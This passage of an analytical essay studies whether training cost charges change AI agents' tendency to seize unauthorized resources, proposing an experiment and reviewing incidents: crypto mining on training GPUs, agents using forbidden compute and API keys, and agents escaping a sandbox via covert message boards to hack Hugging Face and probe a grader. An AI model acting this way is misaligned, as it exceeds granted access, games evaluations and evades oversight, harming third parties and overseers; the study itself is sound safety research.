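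The training tasks should come in two versions. In one, the agent has nothing to acquire, which would show whether a habit learned on permitted tools carries over to a new situation. In the other, the agent can occasionally get extra access during training, which would show whether the charge leads training to reinforce acquiring it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' training-job task is a good starting point for the test. The agent would have a job to finish and a limited allowance of computing time. A configuration file would contain a working login for another team's machine, and the instructions would explicitly forbid the agent from using it. The official way to request more time would work in some attempts and be blocked in others. In another version, the other machine would be useless for the job, so an agent that logged in anyway wouldn't be doing so to finish its work.

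A program would record whether the agent opened the file, tried the login, got in or asked for permission. It should count refusals and broken attempts separately, since an agent that crashes doesn't acquire anything either. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses such labels for written responses. The OLMo-3 study uses a single score, which can't distinguish a refusal or gibberish from a sensible plan that stays within bounds.

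The hardest part is matching the models for length. These made-up results show why a simple count isn't enough:

| | No charge | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average actions per attempt | 30 | 10 |
| Attempts in which the agent sees the login | 300 | 100 |
| Attempts in which it uses the login | 30 | 15 |
| Share of all attempts | 3% | 1.5% |
| Share of attempts in which it sees the login | 10% | 15% |

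The charge halves the number of acquisitions because the agent looks at fewer files. But once the agent has seen the login, it is more likely to use it than an agent trained without the charge. An operator might still welcome the lower total, but the charge has not made the agent more restrained.

One remedy is to give both models the same partly finished attempt, ending just after the login appears, and count what each does next. Both would then have the same history and an equal chance to use the login. The researchers should use attempts from both charged and uncharged models, because a model may behave differently when it continues work unlike its own.

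The researchers could also compare complete attempts by counting only the uncharged agent's first actions on each task, up to the number the charged agent took. Carlon and colleagues used a similar method to compare reasoning at equal lengths. The comparison is imperfect because an agent trained to be brief may do more in each action. Giving the uncharged agent a hard cap would be worse, because the cap itself would give it a motive to acquire resources.

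Acquisition is rare, so the experiment would have to be large. If 5% of uncharged attempts involved it, the researchers would need about 900 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. Blocking the official route would help, since it raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 points in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. At a base rate of 16%, about 250 attempts per group would be enough to detect a halving. These figures assume that attempts are independent and don't account for differences between training runs.

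Finally, the experiment would vary whether the charge covers the other team's machine, and tell the agent which rule applies. If charged models leave the machine alone only when using it incurs the charge, they are responding to the charge. If they also leave it alone when using it is free, and do so more often than uncharged models that started from the same point, the charge has taught them something closer to restraint.

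## What have agents done when their allowance was not enough?

Without an experiment that varies the charge, the best evidence comes from incidents. In four documented cases, agents obtained computing power, paid services or data beyond what their tasks provided. In at least two of them, something the agent needed had run out or was missing. None of the published accounts mentions a cost term in the agent's training.

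### Mining cryptocurrency on the training machines

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to write software and operate a command line. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a firewall alert about the team's training servers, which flagged attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the activity recurred across several training runs. It coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team found from the logs that ROME had started the actions itself.

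The agent had diverted some of the GPUs used for training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. The team calls such actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but it isn't clear what goal the mining served. The team doesn't report a shortage of computing power or describe the agent using anything it mined.

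A token charge would have discouraged the mining only slightly. If starting the mining program took 500 tokens, a price of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens would have lowered the reward by 0.025, however many hours the GPUs then ran. A charge for GPU time would have been a much stronger deterrent. In the earlier decision model, a moderate price made the unmetered machine more attractive because the machine raised the agent's chance of success. Mining did nothing for ROME's tasks, so any price would have made mining less attractive.

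### When the credit ran out

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has described a clearer case of shortage, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used up the credit on the account supplied for an evaluation task. The model then found free computing power online, despite recognising that this broke the task's instructions, and got a passing score. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it charges its models for tokens or tool calls during training.

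The case resembles the hard-cap version of the decision model, in which an agent that can't buy more units gains by getting them elsewhere. It also shows that an agent can understand a rule and still break it. But it is a single attempt, so we can't infer from it how often the same model would have stopped or asked for more credit.

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes something similar. It is one user's report, supported by session records and billing data. The user had split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, set GPT-5.6 Sol to maximum effort, and told each session to keep working until its batch was complete. The user also told them not to use the ChatGPT website, but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which bills for each use.

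One session wrote programs that sent the work through that interface, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. On 19 July 2026, the programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. The session also used a key for Google's Gemini models, but the user couldn't separate that cost from other traffic. The month's OpenAI bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a limit of $600.

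According to the user, the agent switched to the paid interface because it had reached its subscription limit. The user's evidence doesn't settle which came first. In a session record of about 4,400 lines, the code for making paid calls appears in the first 17 lines and the message about the limit appears at the very end. If the record is chronological, the paid calls began before the subscription ran out, so the limit can't have been the reason for them. Whether this was acquisition is also debatable, because the key was in the agent's working folder and the instructions didn't forbid using it.

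The billing data are more useful as an example of incomplete metering. Codex's own request log recorded none of the paid calls, because separate programs made them. A cost term based on that log would have charged almost nothing for 62 million tokens of work.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case began as a test of hacking ability in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

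OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI explains in a longer technical report that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

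METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Over the next five days, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

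The agents obtained login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read ExploitGym's published description and expected the grader to check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version did not check this, so Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

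Some of the activity looks like the general resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted. A language model sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's peak hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

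### Would less effort have prevented it?

OpenAI gave the agents a range of allowances for reasoning tokens, some far larger than its customers can get. Agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board, and those with very high effort drove the incident. This agrees with the more controlled tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, in which models took more shortcuts at high effort than at low effort.

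The timing also supports this reading. The agent that started the main board worked for at least seven hours before asking for help, so an allowance of an hour or two would have ended its run before then. Other agents took days to get from the first message to Hugging Face's servers.

But a limit on each agent may restrain a group less than it restrains an agent working alone. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Suppose a discovery takes two million tokens of work and reading about it takes 1,000. An agent limited to 200,000 tokens could never make the discovery alone, but ten such agents could make it together if they divided the work well.

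A price per token could even encourage this kind of sharing. At the price in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, one ten-millionth per token, an agent would lose 0.2 of its reward by making the discovery alone, but only 0.0001 by reading about it. An agent that is supposed to work alone but uses other agents' discoveries benefits from computation that its task did not provide.

Some agents also took more risks when they had few tokens left, because they had less to lose. Agents on the board recruited them as volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own runs. Some volunteers tried to shut down the software they were supposed to break into, to see whether a modified version would replace it. Others left small programs to report on the grader after their own runs had ended.

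### Tasks with no permitted solution

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and software developer Simon Willison's weblog both describe impossible tasks as the trigger for the cheating. They rely on the same two investigations, so neither adds independent evidence. Controlled tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do support the idea, because blocking the official route led agents to take more shortcuts.

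Similar events happened during training. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to get online through a software service it was allowed to use. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing protein database file. Notes like this grew into the first message board.

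Training also rewarded some agents for doing things their tasks did not allow. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do so. The agent took control of more of its machine than the task allowed, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, as Soubki and colleagues' formula would predict.

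An agent stops working once it solves its task, so an agent with an impossible task is more likely to use its whole allowance, which gives it more time to find the board. This makes the effect of impossible tasks hard to separate from that of effort. OpenAI reports the effects of task difficulty and reasoning effort separately, but not how often agents joined at each effort level on solved and unsolved tasks.

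Even so, the two findings are fairly consistent. If OpenAI ran a similar mix of tasks at every effort level, agents with a large allowance seldom reached the board unless their task was also unsolved. Probably the impossible tasks led agents to look outside, and the large allowances gave them time to succeed. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the agent with the spreadsheet task as having "lots of tokens and no reason to give up".

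The agents in this incident had no permitted way to pass, and a larger allowance could not have given them one, since they already had enough tokens. Removing the 198 tasks would probably have prevented most of the trouble, although OpenAI notes that it is difficult to make sure every problem in a large training run is solvable. Running the models at lower effort would probably have helped too, but then the run would not have measured what they could do at their best.

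In later tests, OpenAI tried a third change, running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. The models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say which part of the change mattered or whether it kept reasoning effort the same.

Charging for tokens might have taught the agents to give up sooner, if the charge had applied to failed attempts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At the rate Xiang and colleagues set for an easy problem, a failed attempt of five million tokens would lose 0.5 of reward. But they lower the rate for problems the model never solves, which would cut the loss to about 0.03, and several other designs charge nothing for failure.

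### Rewarding agents for stopping

OpenAI's main remedy for impossible tasks is to reward agents for stopping safely. It is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders give credit when an agent correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification, or stops when necessary.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its task is broken. If the task isn't broken, the agent has a 50% chance of solving it within the rules, so its overall chance is 5%. It could also break the rules in a way that would produce a correct-looking answer 40% of the time. The table shows the expected reward for each choice.

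| How the grader scores | Keep working within the rules | Break the rules | Report the task as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a pass earns 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A correct report also earns 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| The grader also rejects half of the passes obtained by breaking the rules | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The reward for stopping isn't enough by itself here, because breaking the rules still earns more. It is enough once the grader also catches half of the violations. The same reward wouldn't make the agent give up too soon on a task it rated as probably sound. If it estimated a 40% chance that the task was broken, reporting it would earn 0.12 on average, compared with 0.30 for continuing within the rules.

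This requires the grader to know which tasks are broken. If the grader rewarded every decision to stop, an agent would gain by abandoning hard but solvable tasks, just as a model rewarded for every "I don't know" would gain by giving that answer to hard questions it could answer.

ExploitGym shows how hard it can be to identify broken tasks. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, cannot be solved through the specified weakness, but only 198 had gone unsolved at OpenAI. If the estimate is right, models had produced the correct flag for at least 70 of the impossible tasks, presumably by some other route. A grader that treated every previously solved task as sound would mark an agent wrong for reporting one of these as broken.

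OpenAI also plans training in which agents find exposed credentials and must stay within their original permissions. Unlike a charge for tokens, this directly targets agents' acquiring access they were not given. OpenAI has given no results for either kind of training. Mowshowitz thinks such work is necessary but doubts it is enough, because it addresses the particular symptoms seen in this incident.

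### What a comparison group would add

These cases show that an agent can go beyond the resources it was meant to use, but not whether a charge makes this more or less likely. Testing that would take an experiment like the one outlined earlier. Simpler comparisons could at least test whether a shortage contributed.

| Case | What ran short | Cost term in training | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
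| ROME | Nothing reported | None mentioned in the account of the incident | The same training with a charge for GPU time |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Credit | Not disclosed | The same test with enough credit |
| Codex session | Possibly the subscription allowance | Not disclosed | The user's other nine sessions |
| Hugging Face | A permitted way to pass | None mentioned | The same effort levels on solvable tasks only |

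The Codex user had ten sessions doing the same kind of work, which could have served as a comparison group, but described only one of them. The case looks like an exception if the other nine also reached their limits but stopped, and like a common response if several of them made paid calls.

Public incidents are also a selected sample, because people rarely write about an agent that reached its limit and stopped. Even a complete list could mislead. If developers had trained nine in ten current agents with a charge for tokens, we would expect about nine in ten incidents to involve those agents even if the charge had no effect.

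The Hugging Face data have a similar gap. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the message board or the intrusion. The transcripts show in detail how agents joined, but not how those agents differed from the many thousands that never found the board, including any with equally impossible tasks and equally large allowances.

OpenAI's figures on reasoning effort do include agents that didn't take part in the attack. But the agents influenced one another, so they aren't 1,200 independent observations. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. If that agent had stopped a day earlier, the rates at every effort level might have been much lower.

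OpenAI could reduce this problem by counting how many agents tried to get unauthorised access before they had read anything on the board, then breaking that count down by effort level and by whether any model had solved the task. It probably already has the records to do this. The results would give a better estimate of how much the effort level and impossible tasks each contributed.
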